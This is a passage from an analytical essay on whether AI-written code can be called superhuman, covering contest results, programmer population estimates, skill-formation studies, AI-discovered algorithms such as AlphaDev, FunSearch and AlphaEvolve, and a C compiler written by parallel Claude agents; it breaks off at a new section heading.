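The organisers of the algorithm final had solutions to all five problems before the contest began. This is good evidence that at least some people can write such programs, but it is weaker than it looks, because a problem-setter can start with a clever method and build a problem around it, just as someone can multiply two primes and challenge others to factor the product. Having the solution therefore doesn't prove that the setter could have found it from the problem alone.

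None of the 12 finalists could solve problem C or E in seven hours with only the problem statement, but all of them might be able to in a month.

Psyho says AtCoder's algorithm finals are known for problems that take a great deal of thought and relatively little code. So the finalists, who knew the language, probably had time to write the programs but didn't find the idea behind them. That makes the result more interesting than a machine producing routine code faster than a person can.

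No other competitor in the heuristic final produced a solution as good as OpenAI's, so apparently nobody working alone could have written one in two days. If Psyho's guess is right, though, someone could have done it in a week or two. Programmers can read the winning program afterwards, see which changes it tries and borrow its method, but that doesn't mean they could have written it during the contest.

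The server's scores showed how good each program was, just as the final score in Go shows how well each player did. The wins therefore don't make the code superhuman in the sense of being beyond people's ability to evaluate.

### Does a time limit belong in the definition?

A sceptic could say that these results show only speed, and that a person who needs a week to write what a machine writes in a day is just as able. This objection has some merit, because a two-hour limit set to fit candidates' schedules doesn't mark a natural boundary of human ability.

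But dropping the time limit doesn't work either. A person with unlimited time could write out every possible 200-character program and test each one. With 95 characters on the keyboard, the number of such programs is 396 digits long. Nobody would say that this person is able to write the clever one among them. So "could have written it" always implies a time limit, even if the speaker doesn't state one.

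Sometimes the job itself has a time limit. If a hospital's booking system fails, a fix that takes a week is no use that morning, so an AI that can repair it in an hour when nobody else can has an ability that people lack. If the code is for a library that millions of people will use for ten years, hardly anyone will care whether it took a day or a month to write. Contest time limits depend more on how long people can concentrate and how long the organisers can book the room than on how soon anyone needs the code.

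A machine can also use far more resources than a person in the same time. If NVIDIA's system had run at its peak allocation for all ten hours, it would have used 7,600 chip-hours, which would cost $38,000 at an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour. It beat Xu, but a hundred contestants sharing ideas might have done so too, and the rules require contestants to work alone. Giving both sides the same budget instead of the same hours would be a fairer test of the speed-and-cost sense, and might well produce a different winner.

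AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bars contestants from using generative AI in short heuristic contests from August 2026, except for translation and simple code completion. One reason is that AI systems can now develop and improve solutions from the problem statement alone. Another is that contestants who pay for more expensive plans get better models and more attempts. For long contests, AtCoder plans one division for humans only and another that allows AI.

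I think the time limit should be stated in the claim, not built into the definition of "superhuman". "No person could write this in seven hours" is a valid best-human claim, and it stays true even if somebody manages it in eight. People who report contest results often turn it into the broader claim that no person could write the code at all. Supporting that claim requires a limit long enough that more time would no longer help people much. Neither AtCoder final came close to that, and in Anthropic's test people were still improving well after the two hours were up.

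AtCoder could fairly easily find out more by asking the finalists to keep working on C, E and the heuristic problem for another month, without AI and without seeing anyone's solution, and recording when the first of them catches up. If someone solved C the next morning, the seven-hour result would mostly reflect speed. If all 12 were still stuck after the month, it would be hard to attribute the result to the time limit.

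## How many people could write the code

A programmer who says "I couldn't have written that" is describing only their own ability. In the best-human sense, code is superhuman only if nobody could have written it, and there are tens of millions of other programmers. How many of them could write it depends on how much time they have, what they already know, what they are allowed to look up and whether they are allowed to work together.

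### What help and time add

A little help can quickly increase the number of people who could write the code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once, up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run.

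In a pilot with 20 people, 60% of those without AI finished both tasks, compared with 90% of those with an AI assistant. Screen recordings showed that several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added reminders about that syntax for the main study, where 22 of the 26 people without AI and all 26 people with AI completed the second task. The groups were small and contained different people, so it is unclear exactly how much the reminders helped. Most of the 22 people without AI who finished could presumably not have written the code from memory an hour earlier, but they were able to write it after a brief explanation, some examples and half an hour.

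The effect of extra time depends on how much programmers differ in speed. The best-known ratio of slowest to fastest is 28 to 1, from a 1966 experiment in which Grant and Sackman had 12 professionals debug programs. The slowest person took 170 hours on one program and the fastest took 6.

*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) found two mistakes in the 28:1 figure. It mixes people who worked at an interactive terminal with people who had to wait two hours for each result, and it includes three people who used low-level assembly language when the others used a high-level language. Without these mistakes, the ratio is 9.5 to 1. Comparing the fastest person with the slowest is also a poor method, because the ratio tends to grow as more people take part. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) still cites the 28:1 figure.

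Prechelt split each group into a faster and a slower half and compared the typical member of each. Across data from 61 tasks, the typical member of the slower half usually took about twice as long, and the gap was wider on some programming tasks. Most of these people were computer science students, and some had finished early by doing worse work. Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* excluded such work by using only solutions of acceptable quality. On 21 programming tasks, the faster half of developers were on average 2.44 times as productive as the slower half.

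Some people are much faster than that. Jørgensen cites a company where one of almost 200 programmers completed 8.3% of all the tasks over 12 years, more than 16 times an equal share, though not everyone worked there full time. But about 30% of the variation in Jørgensen's own data came from individual developers doing better on some tasks than on others. Bill Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute likewise found that a developer who is productive on one task isn't necessarily productive on another, according to *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020). Laurent Bossavit, quoted in Communications of the ACM, calls the popular claim that some programmers are ten times as good as others "not even wrong", partly because nobody agrees on what to measure. That is too strong here, because the time people take to finish the same task can be measured.

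A 2:1 ratio sounds modest, but it makes the capable set very sensitive to the time limit. Suppose a routine task takes the median programmer four hours. Suppose also that times follow a lognormal curve, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. This shape was among the best fits to Jørgensen's productivity data. Then:

`share who finish within t hours = Φ(ln(t / 4) / 0.514)`

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and 0.514 is the spread that makes the typical slow programmer take twice as long as the typical fast one. For an imaginary population of 20 million programmers, the results are:

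| Time allowed | Share who finish | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.35% | 70,000 |
| 2 hours | 9% | 1.8 million |
| 4 hours | 50% | 10 million |
| 8 hours | 91% | 18 million |

A machine that finished in an hour would be faster than more than 99% of programmers, even though nine in ten of them could finish the same job by the end of the day. The calculation assumes that every programmer would eventually finish. When people lack the idea a problem requires, as with AtCoder's problem C, another four hours may not enable any more of them to solve it.

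Teams matter most for programs that draw on several specialisms. Suppose a program needs expertise in cryptography, graphics and Japanese tax law, and one programmer in 100 has each kind. Out of 40 million programmers, 400,000 would have each kind, but only 40 would have all three if the three were unrelated. A company could still write the program by hiring one specialist in each field. An AI model with some knowledge of every field will often write programs that combine specialisms in this way. Such programs may be beyond almost every individual but still be ordinary work for a team.

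### Counting programmers

Estimates of how many programmers there are differ by more than a factor of two:

| Estimate | Millions | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| SlashData, third quarter of 2025 | 48.4 | Professionals and amateurs |
| SlashData, early 2025 | 36.5 | Professionals |
| Evans Data, 2019 projection for 2024 | 28.7 | Professionals |
| JetBrains, 2025 | 20.8 | Professionals |

The market research firm SlashData estimates the number of developers from its own surveys of more than 10,000 developers, the number of accounts on the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow, and American and European employment statistics. Its latest total comes from *Global Developer Population* (2025). It defines "developer" broadly. In *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025), its research director says the term covers anyone involved in a software project in any capacity. That includes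 users of visual tools that require little or no code, whose number grew from 5 million in 2022 to nearly 9 million.

JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, publishes the lower figure in its *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground*. The estimate starts from national labour statistics and leaves out students and hobbyists. For countries without data, JetBrains deliberately picks a figure near the bottom of the range for the region. It reports an average error of 14% when it tests the model on past years, but a change of definition can shift the estimate by more. JetBrains' *Global Developer Population Reaches 19.6 Million in 2024* (2025) replaced an earlier estimate of 13.4 million, mostly because the company adopted new data and began counting testers and data scientists separately from occupations that don't involve coding. The revised series shows growth of only 1.4 million in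 the final year.

Evans Data's *Worldwide Developer Population Report* (2025) says that the firm, another research company, bases its estimates on published statistics and a proprietary model, so outsiders can't check how it gets from the statistics to the estimates. For 2019, its *Worldwide Professional Developer Population of 24 Million Projected to Grow* (2019) gave 23.9 million professionals, while SlashData's *Global Developer Population 2019 Community Edition* (2019) gave 13 million. JetBrains' revised figure for that year is 14.1 million, close to SlashData's, but SlashData's count of professionals has since almost tripled while JetBrains' has grown by about half.

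Even good official statistics don't show how many people could write the code. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists 1,895,500 jobs in 2024. JetBrains counts 2.9 million professional developers in the United States for the same year because it includes web developers, database administrators, statisticians and others. SlashData estimates about 9.5 million for North America. None of these organisations tests whether the people it counts can program.

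### One in ten thousand

If there are roughly 40 million developers, a figure between the highest and lowest estimates, a program that one in 10,000 of them could write has a capable set of 4,000 people. A system that beat 99% of developers would reach the "Virtuoso" level of the Levels of AGI scale, but the remaining 1%, or 400,000 people, could still be better than it. Using JetBrains' count makes these numbers about half as large, which hardly changes the argument.

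Someone who reads the program may never have met any of the 4,000 people who could write it. If a programmer's 200 closest colleagues over a career were a random sample of programmers, there would be a 98% chance that none of them were among the 4,000. The program would look impossible to the reader and to everyone the reader could ask, even though thousands of people might find it routine.

Colleagues aren't a random sample of developers. Someone at a company that makes graphics chips may work every day with people who write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on such chips. There seems to be no public count of kernel or compiler specialists, and the closest figures cover broader niches. JetBrains estimates that 49,000 of India's 2,569,000 professional developers worked on software for games consoles in 2024, or about one in 52. If kernel specialists are 200 times rarer than that, they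 are about one in 10,000.

Contest ratings measure skill more directly, but only for people who enter contests. Codeforces, a popular contest site, had 89,352 users who had entered at least six contests and been active in the previous six months, according to one tally. Their median rating was 1143 and their mean was 1205, which suggests a long tail of strong players. Many are students, but even if all were professionals, they would be 0.4% of JetBrains' total.

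The top 1% of that table is about 900 people. Many more people in the world could be that good, because most programmers have never tried. The median user is probably better at algorithm puzzles than most professional programmers, having practised them in their spare time, but not necessarily better at anything else.

### Who stands in for "humans"

Published comparisons rarely involve a random sample of programmers or the best one. Spivey, in *Large Language Models Can Outperform Human Programmers*, describes a December 2024 study in which GPT-4 "outperformed 85% of human programmers" at simple tasks. The programmers were online contest entrants. The claim is fair in the group-relative sense, but 15% of the entrants did better than GPT-4, and the figure doesn't necessarily apply to programmers in general.

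Other studies hire people, as OpenAI did to test CriticGPT and METR did to time its tasks, but small groups can't show that a skill is rare. Suppose a machine beats all 30 people in a study. If 9.5% of programmers could match it, a random sample of 30 would still include none of them one time in 20. This result is therefore compatible with nearly 4 million capable people out of 40 million. Lowering that number to 4,000 with the same confidence would require the machine to beat about 30,000 randomly chosen programmers. No one will run that experiment, so testing known champions is the practical way to support a best-human claim in fields that have them.

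Labels can mislead too. Anthropic's summary of Shen and Tamkin's study called the 52 participants "mostly junior" software engineers. According to the paper, 29 of them had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had been coding for less than four years. Both descriptions may be right, since years of coding aren't the same as years of employment, but each would give a reader a different picture of the group. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* makes the general point that "student" and "professional" often stand in for a level of expertise that nobody measured.

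A newer problem is that participants may also be using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could watch screen recordings. A study that only asks online workers not to use AI may end up comparing one AI system with another, which would make human programmers look more capable than they are.

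### Is the set shrinking?

*GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that AI agents now start 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub. People become good programmers largely by programming, so fewer people may be able to write difficult code in future.

Shen and Tamkin designed their experiment with this worry in mind. After the two Trio tasks, all 52 participants took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% difference (p = 0.01). They also hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and they probably learned from doing so.

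How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants had it write everything, took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it, taking 24 minutes and scoring 86%. The exact scores mean little with groups this small. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been keener to learn.

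Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questioned the popular reading of Shen and Tamkin's paper as proof that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The experiment found no significant difference in speed, so it doesn't prove that AI makes people slower. It is decent evidence that people learn less about an unfamiliar library when an assistant can do the work, at least within one session. But the quiz deliberately left out code-writing questions, so it doesn't directly show that fewer people could write the code. The assistant was GPT-4o, which answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents that need fewer instructions.

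Longer-term evidence is mixed. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. The data didn't show who used AI, so he looked for a pattern in their practice records that resembled AI use: more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick repairs. After ChatGPT's release, most users who showed this pattern more strongly improved slightly less. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain.

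Yao found no significant slowdown among users who had also reached the ICPC or the informatics olympiad, where supervisors enforce a ban on AI. Among recent entrants to the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern did somewhat better in the contest, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.055). One explanation is that strong students use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practising. But choosing easier problems could also produce the same pattern, and the start of the change in practice habits didn't clearly match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

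Experiments in other fields suggest that the design of the tool affects how well people learn. In one that Yao cites, secondary-school pupils with ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better on practice mathematics problems but then 17% worse in an exam without it. Pupils whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers had no such loss. In chess, where computers have beaten everyone for decades, training with them raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find the moves.

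The population estimates don't show a decline yet. JetBrains' count rose by 1.2 million in 2025. SlashData reported slower growth and over a million fewer amateurs in a year. It also reported that the share of developers aged 18 to 24 fell from almost a third in 2022 to 23% in early 2025, which could mean fewer experts in twenty years. None of these counts would show a loss of skill among working developers, because someone who delegates all their coding to an agent still counts as a professional developer.

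The number of people who can produce a given program with AI is almost certainly growing. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described AI letting them do work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI coding tools, but the claim is easy to believe. The number of people who can write the same program without AI could fall at the same time.

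### Superhuman by default

Suppose an AI system writes a program today that 4,000 people could also have written. Over the next thirty years they all retire, and nobody learns to replace them because the system does the work. If the unchanged system then writes the same program again, has it become superhuman?

On a literal reading of the best-human sense, the code has become superhuman, because no living person can now match it. In the same way, somebody can rightly become known as the oldest person in the world because the previous holder of the title died.

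People who call a system superhuman usually mean to describe how capable it is, and it doesn't become more capable when people lose a skill. It should therefore be compared with people who have had a serious chance to learn the skill. Few office workers today could add a long column of figures as quickly as a Victorian clerk, but that isn't evidence that calculators have improved, and many of those workers could presumably match the clerk after a few months of practice. Similarly, even if nobody could write a piece of code this week with their present training, thousands of people might be able to after three years of study.

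A defender of the literal reading could reply that this comparison is with imaginary people. If nobody has the training, researchers can't measure what trained people would do, and they might overestimate the ability people have lost. This is a real problem for new kinds of programs. For older kinds, the programs people wrote before 2022 still exist, often with the dates of every change, so researchers could give a future system the same specifications and compare the results. They could also pay a few dozen people to learn to program without AI and see how far they get, although that would take years.

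The loss of skill could matter more for checking code. Shen and Tamkin's participants fell furthest behind at finding errors, and beginners who write code badly also tend to read it badly. If people who can no longer write a program also can't judge it, there could eventually be no one able to evaluate even an ordinary program, no better than one from 2020.

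## Programs that no person had found before

A few AI-written programs solve problems that experts had already worked on, sometimes for decades, without producing anything as good. That record is better evidence than the usual estimates of who could write a program, which are mostly guesses about people nobody has tested. These programs are the strongest candidates for "superhuman" in the sense of better than the best human, and they are short enough for an expert to read in full.

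### Sorting three numbers

Programs that sort long lists usually split them up and sort the smallest pieces with routines for three, four or five numbers. Computers run these routines constantly, so programmers had tuned them in assembly language, where each line is a single instruction to the processor, such as "copy this value" or "compare these two".

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned writing sorting programs into a game for AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system based on AlphaZero. Each move adds one instruction. The system then runs the program so far on test inputs and scores it on whether the output is correct and on how short or fast the program is. AlphaDev started from an empty program and found a way to sort three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best version written by people.

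Call the numbers A, B and C. The human version makes three comparisons, and each takes four instructions: one to copy a value somewhere safe, one to compare, and two to move values if necessary. Reading the three numbers from memory and writing them back takes six more. AlphaDev's version leaves out one of the copies. It works like this:

1. Put B and C in order, so that B is no larger than C.
2. Compare A with C. The larger goes in third place. Call the smaller one S. The slot for first place still holds A.
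3. Compare S with B. If S is at least as large as B, then B goes in first place and S in second. Otherwise S belongs in first place and B in second.

Before the last comparison, the human version copies S into first place, in case S is smaller than B. But S is either A or C, and C is never smaller than B after step 1. If S is smaller than B, it must therefore be A, which is already in first place, so the copy never changes the result.

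Justine (2023) wrote in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* that the deleted line "looks like it's doing something, but it's actually doing nothing", and was not surprised that computer scientists had missed it for decades.

Tests can also prove this program correct, which they can't do for most software. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) explains that code of this kind contains no fixed numbers and can only compare its inputs with each other. It therefore treats 3, 1, 2 exactly as it treats 900, 7, 20. Three numbers can come in only 13 patterns, six without ties and seven with them, so 13 tests cover every possible input.

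DeepMind translated its routines into C++, and the maintainers of libc++, a widely used standard library, accepted them. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, this was the first change to those routines in over a decade. It made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

The deleted copy accounts for only part of that. The new code also avoids branches, the points where a processor has to guess which instructions come next. People had written branch-free sorting routines before, and critics complained that the library had simply not been using them. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) announced the work in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* under the heading "New algorithms will transform the foundations of computing". Justine found that a complete sorting program ran slower with the new routines, at 255 megabytes per second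 compared with 275 without them.

### How fast people caught up

Within days, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported that GPT-4, a general chatbot model, had suggested the same deletion when prompted with the longer code. GPT-4's task was easier than AlphaDev's because it started from a nearly optimal program and Papailiopoulos knew an improvement existed. Mankowitz and colleagues had found that a random search with no machine learning couldn't match AlphaDev when it started from an empty program, but did match it on the routines for three, four and five numbers when it started from a good one.

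Mankowitz and colleagues also said they had proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. The next month, Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop, and the other has 15, uses no branches, and looks up each number's destination in a small table. The proof presumably covered only the few kinds of instruction that AlphaDev could use. Ullrich and Hack, using a similarly narrow set, also found a minimum of 17, counting the instructions that read and write the numbers.

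Neri's other program weakens AlphaDev's claim more. It is plain C++ that compiles to 18 instructions, and in Neri's measurements AlphaDev's version took 6 to 29% longer to run. Neri thought somebody had very likely written it before. So AlphaDev's program may have been shorter than any earlier one but slower than code that already existed.

Ullrich and Hack later wrote a conventional search program that finds one of the shortest routines in 97 milliseconds on a notebook computer, whereas AlphaDev needed six minutes on Google's specialised chips. They also counted 5,602 equally short solutions, though many differ only in the order of the instructions or the slots used. They had the advantage of knowing what AlphaDev had achieved, but someone with an ordinary computer could evidently have found the missing instruction if they had thought to look.

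AlphaDev's program for sorting four numbers only matched the best human one, at 28 instructions. Ullrich and Hack used two weeks of computing time to show that no shorter program exists with the same instruction set, so people had already found one of the shortest.

AlphaDev's routine for lists that can have two, three or four numbers is based on a more substantial idea. The human version checks the length and then jumps to a separate routine for each case. If there are more than two numbers, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three and then, if there is a fourth, inserts it in the right place. Any programmer can understand the plan from that description. The routine takes 37 instructions instead of 66 and about 5% less time than the human version.

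### FunSearch and the card game

In the card game Set, every card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. The deck has 81 cards, and the largest collection that contains no set has 20. The cap set problem is to find the size of the largest such collection for any number of features.

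With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the number of possible collections has 1,976 digits. DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, searches for programs that build collections rather than searching through the collections directly. A language model writes a short Python function that gives each card a priority. A fixed program then goes through the cards in that order and keeps each one that doesn't complete a set. The system scores the function by how many cards it keeps, then shows the model some of the best functions so far and asks for another.

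A few lines of code can therefore describe a collection of hundreds of cards if the collection has a pattern. Searching for such code restricts the search to patterned answers, which is reasonable in mathematics because record-breaking objects are often symmetrical.

FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards, while the largest previously known had 496. The collection is easy to check because any two cards have exactly one third card that completes a set. A computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third card is never in the collection.

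The mathematicians on the project discovered a symmetry by reading a program that FunSearch wrote for a closely related problem. The program treated the 12 positions in each entry as four groups of three, and rotating the positions within any group left the whole construction unchanged. Nobody had specified this symmetry in advance, and it would have been much harder to notice in a bare list of cards. The researchers then searched only for constructions with that symmetry, which let them tackle much bigger cases. This raised the proven growth rate of the largest set-free collections from 2.2180 to 2.2202 per added feature. The best known upper limit is about 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

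### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch rewrote one short function at a time. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite programs of several hundred lines. People supply a working program and a way to score it. Gemini models generate changes to the program. The system runs and scores each new version, then adds the better ones to a pool of examples for the next round.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers and was the first improvement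 on Strassen's in that setting in 56 years.

The qualifier "in that setting" matters because a method published by Shmuel Winograd in 1968 also needs only 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46 in 1970. Both methods rely on xy being equal to yx, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices. Unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods, they therefore can't be used to multiply larger matrices block by block. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

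About a month after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic improved on AlphaEvolve's method. They published a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers and works wherever division by two is possible. Because they had AlphaEvolve's result to build on, this shows that people could master the method but not that they would have found it on their own.

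AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for Google's data centres, where a scheduler has to decide which machine should run each job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine a score and prefers the highest:

`score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)`

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ. The rule therefore gives higher scores to machines where the job would take equal shares of the free processors and the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 4 processors and 64 GB free has m = 0.125 and scores −4.875. Running the job there would leave 56 GB of memory free with only 2 processors to use it.

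Google says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Google preferred the rule to a neural network partly because engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and debug it. They could also have written it, in the sense that it uses only addition and division, but apparently they hadn't tried this particular combination among the many plausible ones.

These successes are selected examples. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best answer people had already found on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

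### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

The strongest example from 2026 is an algorithm that many experts believed could not exist. An internal Anthropic model discovered it, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published it in October in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The list −7, −2, 1, 3, 6 does, because −7 + 1 + 6 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inwards from both ends for two others that cancel it. For n numbers this takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of n places (all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP) takes about n³ steps.

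About a dozen papers between 1976 and 2018 made the shortest-paths method slightly faster, but none lowered the exponent. Researchers eventually hypothesized that neither exponent could be lowered, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new algorithm lowers both, from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

The algorithm matters because it shows that the hypotheses are false, but it has no practical use so far. For a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves less than 2% of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous overhead outweighs that saving.

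Earlier work had shown how to reduce both problems to multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one when only some entries of the answer matter. People knew they could either compute each wanted entry separately or use a fast method to compute the entire answer. The new algorithm uses a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips every branch that isn't needed for any wanted entry. This saves enough work because many entries share the same branches.

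Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried this kind of approach with other formulas for fast multiplication, without success. The formula that works uses ten multiplications and had been in print since Arnold Schönhage published it in 1981.

The researchers simplified and strengthened the model's algorithm, extended it to other problems, and explained it without the field's usual technical language. They and the model also found versions with slightly better exponents, but the researchers left these out because they were much more complicated. Claude checked the main results in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs.

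### From "nobody had" to "nobody could"

A new program is evidence about human ability only if people had wanted it and tried to write it. Probably nobody has written a program that prints the tide tables for Whitby in Roman numerals, but millions of people could.

How much it says depends on how long they tried. Suppose people have worked on a problem for T years and would have solved it eventually, but an AI system gets there first, at a random point in their search. The chance that they would have solved it within another t years is then:

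`t / (T + t)`

If people had been trying to find a program for 50 years, there is a 17% chance that another ten years would have been enough, and a 50% chance that another 50 would. If they had been trying for two days, there is a 78% chance that they would have finished within another week. This is only a rule of thumb, because it assumes steady effort and people don't choose problems for AI systems at random. But it shows why the fact that no person had found a program can be strong evidence after decades of trying and almost none after two days.

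AlphaDev's saving is fairly weak evidence of superhuman ability. Programmers had used and tuned small sorting routines for decades, but it isn't clear that many had looked for a redundant instruction in this one. Mankowitz and colleagues mention an older search tool that could handle programs of up to 21 instructions, so people seem to have had the means to find the saving. The data-centre rule is also weak evidence. It suits Google's own machines and jobs, so hardly anyone outside the company could have tried to find it.

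The cap set result is harder to classify as superhuman. Excellent mathematicians had worked on the problem, but they put much of their effort into how the size of the largest collection grows with the number of features, and less into finding the largest collection for exactly eight features. The matrix result is stronger evidence because researchers had looked for ways to beat Strassen's method on small matrices for half a century, often with computers.

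People who catch up with an AI already know that a solution exists and have often seen it, so their speed is weaker evidence of human ability than it seems. Neri's 14-instruction program is better evidence than most, because no one could have copied it from AlphaDev and DeepMind had said such a program was impossible.

A defender of the word "superhuman" can accept all this and point to the shortest-paths problem. Able people worked on it for decades, published every small gain, and would have become famous for a large one. If that doesn't show a limit of human ability, it is hard to say what would. Sceptics can reply that someone might have succeeded the next year, but they could say the same of any unsolved problem, however long people had worked on it.

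This is a good reply, and the near miss in the footnote doesn't refute it. Two leading experts had the right general approach, so it is easier to believe that somebody would eventually have tried Schönhage's formula. Their near miss also shows that the failure wasn't due to a lack of interest or skill. The hypotheses themselves may have held back the search, since researchers who believe that no faster algorithm exists have less reason to look for one, and the field had put much of its effort into connecting hard problems to each other.

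Those decades of failure had also wrongly persuaded many experts that there was nothing to find. Failure is good evidence that a problem is very hard for people, but much weaker evidence that it can't be solved. There is good evidence that nobody would have found this algorithm in the next few years without AI, but not that nobody ever could have. The most natural test would be to see whether people could find it on their own, but those best placed to do so have now read it.

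## Large AI-written programs: readable line by line, rarely read in full

AlphaDev's sorting routine has 17 instructions, and an expert can think about each one. AI agents now also write programs of 100,000 lines or more. A competent programmer could write almost any of those lines, but nobody could write them all as quickly, and hardly anyone reads them all.

### A compiler in two weeks

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor runs, and one mistranslation can silently break the compiled programs. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust without internet access. According to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the work took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code.

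The agents also generated 140 million tokens (words or parts of words). If a line of code takes about ten tokens, the finished compiler makes up less than 1% of that. The rest was presumably reasoning, commands, tests and code that the agents later replaced.

Each agent worked in a loop. It claimed a task, wrote the code, merged it with the others' work and started again. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests that showed the agents whether they were making progress. The setup worked until the agents tried to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, which is one huge job instead of hundreds of small ones. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

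Carlini worked around this problem with GCC, a compiler that people have been developing since 1987. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down which ones caused the fault. Nobody had to read the new compiler to find its bugs this way, but the method needed an older compiler that people had written.

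The finished compiler could build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. It also compiled several databases and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the code it generated for the first stage of booting an x86 PC took more than 60 kilobytes, over Linux's limit of 32, so GCC still has to compile that part. By the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke working features, and Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations without fully succeeding.

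Other people soon tested the compiler. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), it compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but linking them into one program failed with 40,784 errors. Carlini's demonstration had used GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain the difference. The tester also used the compiler to build the database SQLite, which then answered every query correctly but took 2 hours 6 minutes on a benchmark that a GCC build without optimisation finished in 10.3 seconds.

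A single query accounts for about 98% of those two hours. Without it, the slowdown is roughly tenfold. The new compiler more likely mistranslated part of SQLite than slowed the query through poor use of registers, the processor's small, fast storage, as the tester claims. The tester says that each of a billion steps became about four times as slow, but that would make the whole query only four times as slow. GCC's version also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too little time for a billion steps. A mistranslation could change how SQLite chooses to search the table without changing its answers, so a test that checks only the answers would miss it.

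Other results were less extreme. Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, found that a small simulator compiled with Claude's compiler ran 12% faster than when compiled with GCC without optimisation, but 2.76 times slower than with optimisation on. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a spoof with real measurements, reports an average performance loss of more than 70% across eight standard test programs.

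### What people would have needed

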